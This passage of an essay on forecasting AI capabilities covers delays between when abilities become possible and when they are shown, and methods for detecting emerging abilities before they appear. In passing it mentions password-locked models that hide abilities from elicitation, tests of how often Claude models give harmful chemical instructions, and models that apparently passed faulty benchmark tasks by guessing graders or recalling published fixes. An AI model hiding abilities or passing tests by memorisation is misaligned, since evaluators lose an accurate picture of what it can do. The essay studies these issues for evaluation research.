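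Differences in computing probably don't explain this either. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average October result used $100 to $1,000 of computing, roughly what Astra had for each problem. However, Astra had to produce a Lean proof within its budget, while only 42% of the October results came with a complete one. Some of the 12 solutions may also have come from people or other systems. The results still suggest that ability grew quickly during the autumn, on top of the gains Astra had already brought. Barry and Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability by September.

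Mathematicians disagree about how new the ideas are. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects their first impressions. Tim Santens had thought one of the October results, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer called two of the solutions "deeply creative". He found that they used a technique from his own papers, on problems he considered as far apart as they could be. His example supports both explanations, because anyone who had read the papers could have used the technique, but seeing that it applied took unusual ability.

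Better elicitation also contributed. OpenAI published the prompt it used for another result, a proof of a 50-year-old conjecture. The prompt told the model to divide the work among up to 64 agents. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* quotes the mathematician Sutherland as saying that most of the prompt is there to make the model "put in the effort". Nobody can check how much similar prompts contributed to the October results, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them.

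### A rerun that would decide

Testers could give the same problems to models of different ages to learn whether a solution required new ability or whether nobody had tried the problem on an earlier model. Thirty problems that AI solved after May 2026 would be a suitable set. The testers would need access to GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and the unreleased model behind the October results, so OpenAI would have to cooperate.

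Every model would get the same scaffold, the same budget and an instruction to prove or disprove each statement. It would have no web access, and its offline library and training data would both have to end before the first solution appeared. The training data condition is easy to meet for the FrontierMath Erdős problems, because the newest training data of any model that Epoch had evaluated by October ended in June, before anyone solved them. It is harder to meet for the unit distance conjecture, because training data from June could include the disproof.

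Thirty attempts at each problem would be enough to detect a modest ability. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail all 30 only about 4% of the time. At $300 an attempt, the full set would cost at most $270,000 per model, not much more than Epoch spent on Astra. The newest model would have to repeat its successes in fresh attempts. The problems are on the list because it solved them, so its original results would make it look more reliable than it is.

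Some attempts should include hints. In one group of attempts, the model would get the neutral instruction. In another, it would be told to look for a disproof, and in a third, that a solution exists. If GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded only with hints, the number of extra attempts it needed without them would measure how much the hints helped. To keep skill with Lean from affecting the result, the models could write their proofs in ordinary language, and mathematicians could grade them without knowing which model wrote each one.

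If the older models solved nearly as many problems as the newer ones, the wave would mostly reflect neglect, and the abilities would have existed since those models were trained. If the success rate rose sharply with each generation at the same budget, most of the ability would be new. A mixed result seems likely, with the older models solving some problems at a much higher cost. For those problems, how long the ability had existed would depend on how much a team in the spring of 2026 would have been willing to spend.

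### Abilities known inside companies first

Outsiders can't elicit abilities from a model they can't use, so they may also not see an ability until the company announces it or releases the model. On 1 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten open problems. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball's prediction that everyone would soon be able to use Astra. By September, Epoch's paper could report the model's actual prices, so outsiders probably waited less than two months for access.

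The October results also came from an unreleased model. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. The company can sometimes publish quickly, as its paper on the step towards the Riemann hypothesis is dated 30 September, six days before the release. But this date doesn't show when the model first became able to write the paper.

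Announcements also leave out the failures that would help a forecaster judge how close the next ability is. Brown mentioned that Astra had failed on other problems, including some of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A writer guessed in a comment on Understanding AI that Astra had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved in their own research but never published, so it doesn't rely on companies' choices. In the first round, in February 2026, experts judged that Google DeepMind's system Aletheia had solved six of ten problems. In the second round, as Adamczewski and Bloom describe it, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and sent 39 solutions to 30 referees, who didn't know which system had written them.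 Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The two rounds used different problems, so comparing their scores doesn't measure how far public systems are behind company ones. Running both kinds of system on the same unpublished problems would measure this.

FrontierMath Erdős comes closer, because it compared a pre-release model with four others on the same tasks. On two of the conjectures, Astra succeeded ten times and the other models failed eight times, which suggests that an unreleased model can be much more reliable than its predecessors on particular problems. The gap for outsiders lasted only until Astra's release.

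Security findings can stay private for longer. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its skill at finding software flaws. Hoel points out that people later reproduced Anthropic's leading example by searching thoroughly with existing models. Withholding Mythos therefore didn't keep that ability private, though the ability may have been more expensive to use without it.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the United States government before the public. They are withholding the names of the algorithms and the methods, and say there is no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency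 had confirmed the discovery was new and valid. The ability has therefore been exhibited inside the companies, and governments know about it, but no outsider has seen a working instance.

Two companies made such findings separately. As with many simultaneous inventions, this suggests that the ability had recently come within reach of any laboratory with a comparable model. The statement may also help others make similar findings sooner, because anyone with a capable model now knows that there are weaknesses to find. A hint of this kind helped GPT-5.5 Pro disprove the unit distance conjecture, but this one is weaker because the companies haven't revealed which algorithms to examine.

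## Can an ability be detected before anyone shows it?

In all these cases, people learned of an ability because a model succeeded at something. Some researchers have looked for signs that appear earlier, when models still score no better than chance on ordinary tests.

Ordinary scores give little warning of a new ability. A language model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next in a text, and its loss is the average of −ln p, measured in nats. Loss falls smoothly with more training compute, so developers can predict it well. But the score on a particular task may stay at chance through much of that improvement and then rise quickly, which researchers call emergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric or a mixture of tasks partly explains many reported jumps, but that others reflect real transitions in the model.

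### Fine-tuning weaker models

A model may fail a task when given a few examples in its prompt but succeed after fine-tuning on a few thousand. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used the amount of fine-tuning a model needs to estimate how far it is from succeeding without fine-tuning.

They worked with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. On four benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints all scored near chance, while the two larger models had risen above it by the end of training. The researchers could therefore make a forecast from the smallest model alone and check it against the others. The method has five steps:

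1. Take checkpoints of the small model and record the loss of each.
2. Fine-tune every checkpoint on the task several times, using anything from the full set of training examples down to a few hundred.
3. For each amount of data, find the loss at which the score starts to rise. Snell and colleagues describe the score as A × max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the checkpoint's loss, B is the score before any improvement, A is the slope afterwards, and E is the loss at the turning point. With more fine-tuning data, E is higher, so weaker models begin to succeed.
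4. Fit the "emergence law", E(D) = k(log D)^α + C, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants.
5. Extrapolate to a model without fine-tuning. Because log 0 is undefined, D is set to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Suppose k is 0.05, α is 1 and C is 1.7, with natural logarithms. The score then starts to rise once the loss falls to 2.11 with 4,000 fine-tuning examples, or to 2.01 with 500. The forecast for a prompt with five examples is 1.78. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.95 would see the model succeed after fine-tuning and could estimate how much further the loss has to fall before it succeeds with the five-example prompt.

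All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the true turning point. Snell and colleagues then left out the most advanced small checkpoints to see how early they could have made a successful forecast.

| Benchmark | Task | Training compute at emergence, relative to the models used for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
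| CoLA | Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice questions about everyday life | 1.9 times |

In these figures, any forecast within 0.1 nats is a success, which is fairly generous. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 models, the 70-billion-parameter model and one with 325 billion differed by about 0.15 nats. The same gap corresponds to a smaller difference in size among small models, because their loss falls faster as they grow. On GSM8K, one forecast failed although an earlier one had succeeded.

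Of the models Snell and colleagues made forecasts for, Llama 2 was the closest to a frontier model. No Llama 2 model solved more than 0.16% of APPS, a set of hard programming problems. They forecast that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger Llama 2 model to check this against.

The method needs training examples and a series of comparable checkpoints, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. It also assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities, which may not hold for models with a different design or models trained by distillation. Fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Fine-tuning might also create the ability it detects, but that matters less here than in a test of a finished model, because the forecast is about a future model.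 Snell and colleagues don't know why the turning point moves, so they can't say when the pattern would fail.

Later work questions whether there is a single turning point to forecast. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models split into one group that could handle longer sums and another that mostly couldn't. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, another open model family. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned to continue a repeated sequence, but at different times. Some runs of smaller models never did. Snell and colleagues fitted each forecast to checkpoints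 from a single run, so their stated uncertainty doesn't include variation between runs.

### Extrapolating from rare successes

A benchmark that gives one attempt at each of a hundred questions can't distinguish a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts from one that succeeds once in 1,000, because both will usually score zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such low success rates by having a model attempt each question until it succeeded once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts. If the second success comes on attempt 40,000, the estimated rate is 2/40,000, or 0.005%.

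They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used all but the largest to predict its success rate. If the loss on each token of the right answer falls as a power of model size N, the success rate should follow

P(N) = exp(−cN^(−α))

where c and α are constants for the task. Each tenfold increase in size then multiplies −ln P by the same factor. For example, suppose one model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and a model ten times larger succeeds once in 1,000. −ln P has fallen from 11.5 to 6.9, a factor of 0.6. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to 4.1 and then 2.5, which correspond to success rates of 1.6% and 8.3%. A forecaster could draw this curve while both existing models still scored zero on the benchmark.

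The table compares Hu and colleagues' predictions for the largest model with its measured success rates.

| Task | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs (first series) | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| Writing short programs (second series) | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Working out dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the first result, but the film prediction was 19% too high. The forecasts also extended only to a model trained with about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest, which is about as far ahead as Snell and colleagues forecast.

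The formula didn't hold for a harder set of eight tasks, which tested whether models could learn unusual patterns from examples. On five of them, success grew faster than the formula predicts, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain two ways of solving a task, one of which starts worse but improves faster. They fitted this explanation to results they already had and did not test it on a new model. On the other three tasks, the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts.

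The method also needs an automatic checker and a task that a model can't pass by guessing. On a four-option question, lucky guesses hide any change in the model's success rate from 0.001% to 0.1%. Fine-tuning doesn't have this limitation, since Snell and colleagues used it on two multiple-choice benchmarks.

Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied a similar extrapolation to commercial models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, but to predict how the same model would behave over many more prompts. They generated 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous substances, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku were to give a particular harmful answer to each prompt. They then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities in a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts, and used it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000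 other prompts.

Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed sentence from the model's token probabilities. This takes much less computation than sampling, but it misses other harmful answers. They also drew both sets of prompts from the same source, whereas a determined attacker would change approach after each failure. The results show that testers can use this kind of extrapolation on a leading company's models, but they provide no evidence about what a larger model will be able to do.

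If a model never succeeds, there is no curve to extrapolate, and the tester can only set an upper limit on its success rate. After n independent failures, the limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) calculates that after 256 failures the limit is still about 1.2%. After 100,000 failures, it is 0.003%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion by splitting a rare event into a series of less rare ones.

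Testers can split a long task in the same way, by starting an agent at several points and measuring its success on each part. Google DeepMind did this in 2024 with a four-part task that involved implementing a research paper. Two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at every part. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines how many more attempts an agent with this record could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%.

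The answer depends on what happens after a failure. Ten failures at each part are compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% per part. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of about 0.006%. The record then covers 185 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one part. If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes don't have to be consecutive, and the record covers only 10 attempts.

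Both figures assume that an agent does no better after reaching a stage by itself than when testers place it there. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) found that splitting tasks makes estimates less variable but biases them. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Højmark's team reported that such estimates can be lower than the agent's real success rate on the whole task.

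Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind suggests combining such partial results into one measure, the number of bits of help a model needs to finish a task, much as Gowers measures the value of a hint. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, she hopes this number will fall steadily from one model to the next, so that testers can predict when it will reach zero.

### Hidden abilities during training

Measuring rare successes requires a model that sometimes succeeds. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) changed how they instructed models that were still failing at a task, and found that the models already had the ability. They trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. The prompt was a set of numbers describing size and colour.

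With plain prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. Park and colleagues then tried two other methods on checkpoints saved during training. One prompted the model for a stronger blue than the training images contained. The other added the component for "blue" to the model's internal activity. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

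The timing is the best evidence that the ability was already there. Both methods failed until about the same point in training, then succeeded in every run. If steering had made the circle blue by itself, it should have worked at 3,000 steps too. Park and colleagues conclude that a model first learns to vary size and colour separately, and only later learns to connect this ability to ordinary prompts.

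The delay was longer with photographs of celebrities. After two million training steps, plain prompts still didn't produce women wearing hats, a combination missing from the training images, but steering produced them from about 500,000 steps onward.

The researchers only hypothesize that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities in this way. Their main experiments tested two or three simple concepts in images of 32 by 32 pixels and did not use frontier models. A tester also has to know which concept to look for and how to represent it inside the model, which is easy for "blue" but much harder for an ability such as planning a cyberattack. Steering can still miss abilities. In *The Elicitation Game*, it failed to recover answers from the password-locked language models.

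Baherwani and colleagues found something similar in language models. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it uses. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from a checkpoint that could do a task into the previous checkpoint, which couldn't, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the missing performance. This identifies what the earlier checkpoint lacked, but it can't be used to forecast the ability because it requires the later checkpoint.

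A forecaster needs an internal sign that appears before the ability does. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studied how small transformers learn to continue repeated sequences. When a token such as "A" appears again, the model must find the first "A" and copy the token that followed it. This ability depends on an attention head that looks at the previous token, and that head forms before the ability appears.

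Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seed. They acquired the ability after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, and the head appeared a median of 975 steps earlier. Models that formed the head earlier nearly always acquired the ability earlier. The order in which the models crossed a training-loss threshold was an equally good predictor of the order in which they acquired the ability, but it gave only 50 steps of warning. The timing can therefore vary randomly between runs, as Baherwani and colleagues found, and still be predictable within each run.

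The sign can also give false alarms. Howe made up a language in which looking at the previous token was useful by itself, and trained ten models that had no opportunity to learn to copy sequences. The head that looks at the previous token still formed in all ten. The false alarms disappeared when the head counted as a warning only if copying improved slightly at the same time. Across 80 runs, the warning came about 84% of the way to the ability, so a forecaster could estimate when the ability will appear by multiplying the time of the warning by about 1.19. Howe fixed a range around this figure in advance, and all five models in a new test fell within it.

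*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports a much earlier warning. It used a single attention score, measured after 0.36% of training, to predict when six other Pythia models would acquire an ability. All six predictions were within 25% of the true time. But Howe found that Pythia models of several sizes learned to copy sequences after about the same amount of text. If that also holds for these six models, a forecaster could have done well by predicting the same time for all six.

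None of these experiments used a frontier model. According to Howe, applying the method to one would require knowing which component comes before the ability being forecast. Researchers know this for sequence copying, but not for most abilities that matter for safety. To measure how often a warning would be false, companies would also need comparable models in which they had deliberately blocked the ability. They usually train one leading model at a time and have no such models.

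### Abilities that no method reaches

Every method above requires someone to name the ability first. Fine-tuning needs examples of the task, repeated sampling needs a way to recognise success, and steering needs a known concept. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) notes that developers often fail to foresee what new models can do. People won't collect examples of a task or write a checker for it if they haven't thought of it.

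Some abilities can't be detected in advance even when a tester can name them. A tester in 2025 could have asked models to disprove the unit distance conjecture, but had no disproof to use as a training example. Fine-tuning on solved problems would have helped only if the improvement carried over to this one. Measuring a very low success rate would have been too expensive. The low end of rybindmitry's estimate for the successful run is $100. At that price, 100,000 attempts would have cost $10 million, and mathematicians would have had to check any proof that looked plausible.

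*From Approximation to Emergence* lists as an open problem whether researchers can automatically find internal measures of progress. An automatic search might reveal a new component forming in a model even if nobody had specified an ability to look for. Researchers would still have to work out what the component does, probably by testing the model on many different tasks.

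## How should a forecast allow for the wait between possible and shown?

Forecasters can't detect every ability in advance, but they can allow for the chance that one exists undetected. To do this, they need to estimate when the ability will become feasible and how long people will then take to exhibit it. Both are uncertain, so each estimate should be a probability distribution over possible dates or lengths of wait.

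### Combining the two distributions

Suppose a forecaster thinks an ability will become feasible at the start of 2027, 2028 or 2029, with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. From then on, there is a 60% chance in each year that somebody exhibits it, if nobody has done so already. Let f(s) be the chance that the ability becomes feasible at the start of year s, and h the yearly chance of exhibition. The chance that somebody has exhibited the ability by the end of year t is then

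P(t) = Σ f(s) × [1 − (1 − h)^(t − s + 1)]

where the sum covers every year s up to t. If the ability became feasible in 2027, people have had two years to exhibit it by the end of 2028, and the chance that they have is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If it became feasible in 2028, they have had one year, and the chance is 60%. The total is 0.5 × 84% + 0.3 × 60%, or 60%.

| By the end of | Chance that it is feasible | Chance that somebody has exhibited it | Chance that it is feasible but unseen |
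|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2028 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 2029 | 100% | 84% | 16% |
| 2030 | 100% | 94% | 6% |

Someone betting on a demonstration by the end of 2028 should use the 60% figure. Someone planning defences against misuse should use the 80% figure, because a criminal group might be the first to find the ability.

The forecaster may also be unsure about h. Suppose it is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, which still averages 60%. The chance that nobody has exhibited the ability by the end of 2031 then rises from about 3% to 11%, because a low h allows a very long wait. This fits the history of invention better, since most waits were moderate and a few were extremely long.

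Whether a forecast should add a wait also depends on where its feasibility dates come from. A trend line through published test scores already includes the usual wait, because each score entered the data only after someone had elicited the capability and published the result. A forecaster who extends such a line and then adds a wait counts the delay twice.

### What changes the yearly chance

The yearly chance, h, depends first on how many people try. If people make n serious attempts in a year, each with an independent chance q of success, then h = 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at 10%, nine attempts give a yearly chance of 61%, while two give 19%.

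Cost limits the number of attempts. If the price of an attempt halves every year and the budget stays the same, nine attempts in one year become 18 in the next and 36 in the year after, which raises h from 61% to 85% and then 98%. When prices are falling quickly, a constant h is therefore too low for later years. A larger reward also allows more attempts by increasing the budget, as it has for programming.

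Somebody also has to recognise a success. Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of code, which nobody could have read in a day but a computer could check. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that support the Lean proof language endorsed the proof the next day. If a model wrote an equally remarkable plan for reducing crime, people might need years to find out whether it worked. For tasks like that, the forecaster should lower h even if many people are trying.

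Secrecy delays public exhibition of a capability but not its first appearance inside the company, so a forecast about what outsiders will see needs to allow extra time. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation for that model, dates the start of Anthropic's internal use of an early version to 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the model's test results six weeks later, on 7 April, without making the model generally available. The wait can be longer for findings that a company considers dangerous, such as the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding.

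A delay in measuring a model can mislead forecasters even after the model has been announced. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts how long a software task a model would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The longest published figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks before the survey opened, but METR did not publish its measurement of the model, 3.1 hours, until 8 May. Much of the progress the experts expected by December had therefore already happened.

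### What failed attempts show

A forecaster also has to decide how much to learn from attempts that failed. Let p be the probability, before the attempts, that a model has the ability, and let d be the chance that the attempts would have revealed it if so. If the model has the ability, the attempts all fail with probability 1 − d. If it doesn't, they are certain to fail. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the ability after they have failed is

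p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose a forecaster gives a capability a 50% chance of being possible. If a weak effort had a 20% chance of demonstrating the capability were it possible, the effort's failure lowers the forecaster's probability only to 44%. If a thorough effort had a 90% chance, its failure lowers the probability to 9%. If nobody has tried, the absence of a demonstration is no evidence that the capability is impossible.

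Repeated attempts with the same method raise d only up to a limit. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a tester's scaffold can bring out the ability, and that if it can, each attempt succeeds 20% of the time. One attempt gives d = 10% and twenty give d = 49%, but d can't exceed 50%. A forecaster who starts at 50% that the ability is possible therefore can't go below one third, however many attempts fail. Trying a different scaffold would be more informative than repeating the same one.

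Faulty tests lower d as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 programming tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In one task, the grading program required a function name that wasn't in the task description, so it would reject a correct solution that used any other name.

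If the faulty tasks reject all correct work, d is at most about 41% for a task picked at random from the 138. A failure would then lower a probability of 50% only to 37%. Successes on these tasks can mislead too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning showed that it remembered the release notes for the software it was repairing.

In the worked example, suppose 2028 ends and nobody has exhibited the ability. The earlier probability that it was feasible was 80%, and if it was, the chance that somebody would have shown it by then was 60/80, or 75%. With p at 80% and d at 75%, the same formula still gives a 50% probability that the ability has been feasible for a year or more.

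A forecaster who is unsure about h should also lower the estimate of h as time passes without a demonstration, because the lack of one suggests that few people are trying, or that they are trying the wrong things. In the version where h is either 90% or 30%, two years without a demonstration make the lower value much more likely, and the chance of exhibition in 2029 falls from 60% to 46%.

### A forecast for two levels of elicitation

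*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) looks about a year ahead to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults. It gives separate forecasts for models with little elicitation and models with a lot.

Each forecast took two steps. The first was to fit a straight line between the release dates of the best models and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The second was to fit an S-shaped curve between a model's rating and its benchmark score. The line gave the expected rating at a future date, and the curve converted that rating into an expected score.

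They compared this method with five others by using earlier results from 38 models to predict later ones. Its typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. A method based on a summary of several benchmarks did slightly better, with an error of 8.2 points, but the scores it required weren't available for all the leading models. Some of these tests covered only two months, so they provided little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

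For the low-elicitation forecast, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in a simple scaffold, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per attempt. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best results on public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in their scaffold but 62.2% in the best public one.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
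| Score with a simple scaffold at the start of 2026 | 54% to 55% | 76.8% |
| Best published score at the start of 2026 | 85% to 87% | 80.9% |
| When the best published score would reach 90% | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| When a simple scaffold would reach 90% | January 2028 | Before the end of 2026 |

The forecasts are ranges because the paper's summary and introduction give slightly different figures. The simple-scaffold result comes from *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026), which reported a new run of many models with identical instructions. Claude Opus 4.5, available since November, came first. Epoch AI measured the same model at 77%. Opus 4.5 also had the best published score at the turn of the year, from Anthropic's own test, which *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (Kanchwala, 2025) reported at the model's release.

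The high forecast was therefore four to six points too high, and the low forecast was about 22 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected a gap of at least 30 points between the two levels of elicitation, but the actual gap was four. They judged the overall pace fairly well, but they assumed that a simple scaffold would continue to understate a model's ability as much as it had with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

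One reason is that developers had trained newer models to reason at length, so using a simple scaffold no longer meant using little computing. The February leaderboard ran most of its top models at a high reasoning setting. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for this development and so might be too conservative, which proved true of the low forecast but not the high one.

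Their forecast for 90% was more accurate. They expected the best published score to reach it around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027, and on 7 April Anthropic reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview. They expected a simple scaffold to reach 90% almost two years later. Vals AI, which uses a minimal scaffold, has already recorded scores for Claude Opus 5 of 98% on the quickest tasks, 97% on tasks that take a person 15 minutes to an hour, and 90% on those that take one to four hours. The average across all these tasks is about 97%.

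It is less clear how much programming ability these scores represent. OpenAI's audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, failing only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. It might have guessed what the grading program required or remembered the published solutions. When Anthropic used its usual threshold to remove tasks that showed signs of memorisation, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. This is good evidence that the newer model was better, but a weaker check on whether 90% accurately measured either model's ability. The forecast of when a score would reach 90% may have come true partly because the answers were public.

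### Extrapolation and task difficulty

Pimpale and colleagues could extend a trend because models were already solving some of the tasks. For tasks that AI can't do at all or does very badly, Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, considers it much better to reason from the task's difficulty than to extrapolate from what AI can already do. In his account, difficulty depends on how much computing and data the task needs and how easily a developer can reward success. He considers extrapolation often more reliable for predicting the rate of progress on tasks that AI already does with some competence.

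Erdil's case against relying on extrapolation is mostly historical. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could specify in rules, but neural networks soon learned many tasks without such rules. Later economists described AI as a technology for making predictions, shortly before models began to write and draw. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. People extrapolating at the time had no trend to extend for these abilities because they had no scores to plot.

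Reasoning from difficulty can start from the human brain, which proves that a task is possible with a certain amount of computing. Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over the first 30 years of life (roughly a billion seconds). Leading developers passed this amount of training computation around 2023, so he concludes that the main thing missing is an algorithm that learns as well as the brain does.

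To estimate when people will develop human-level AI, Erdil treats evolution as a search that used at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit he bases on thermodynamics. AI developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total, and he expects that to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any factor of ten between what developers have used and 10⁴⁵, then starting from 10³⁰, the growth covers three of the 15 factors of ten, a 20% chance of success. Starting from 10²⁶, it covers three of 19, or 16%. Erdil halves the 20% to allow for errors in the method, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computing.

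The main weakness of this method is that its answer depends on a range nobody can check. If the upper limit were 10³⁶ instead of 10⁴⁵, the same reasoning would give three factors of ten out of six, or 50%. Erdil's estimate could be wrong by a large factor for years without anyone finding out, whereas a forecaster who extrapolates a benchmark learns within months whether the extrapolation was wrong.

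Recent results support extrapolation over short periods. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on that survey as people who expected it later. Predicting next year's scores accurately is therefore little evidence that a forecaster is right about abilities that don't exist yet.

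Forecasters have done worse on tasks that models mostly failed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey in which the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one recent set, a level the median expert had expected to take about five years. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

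Mathematics is a more extreme case. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in late 2023, and the combined forecast gave even odds that AI could wire a new house within 17 years and solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after three years. Erdil's argument suggests the opposite order for the two tasks. He expects machines to catch up with people sooner in scientific reasoning than in seeing and moving, because evolution had much less time to improve how people do science. His method pointed in the right direction before the proof, but one early success doesn't make it reliable.

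The two methods also estimate different dates. A trend in published scores predicts when an ability will be shown, so a forecaster shouldn't add a wait, but should allow for secrecy if the question is about what companies have privately. The trend may still rise too slowly if testers keep the token budget fixed, since newer models gain more from larger budgets. Reasoning from difficulty predicts when an ability will come within reach, so the forecaster needs to add the time it takes somebody to build the system, elicit the ability and recognise the result.

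### How the wording of a question changes the date

Asking the same question in a different format can change the forecast by many years. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely human-level AI was to be feasible by certain years, and the other half in which year its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group put the 50% date 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. A forecaster comparing two surveys could easily mistake such a difference for a wait between feasibility and exhibition.

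Prediction platforms usually need public evidence to settle a question. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has long asked when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. A system that a company tested but kept secret wouldn't count. Such a question therefore always resolves after the system becomes feasible, and forecasters who understand the rules will give later dates than they would for feasibility alone.

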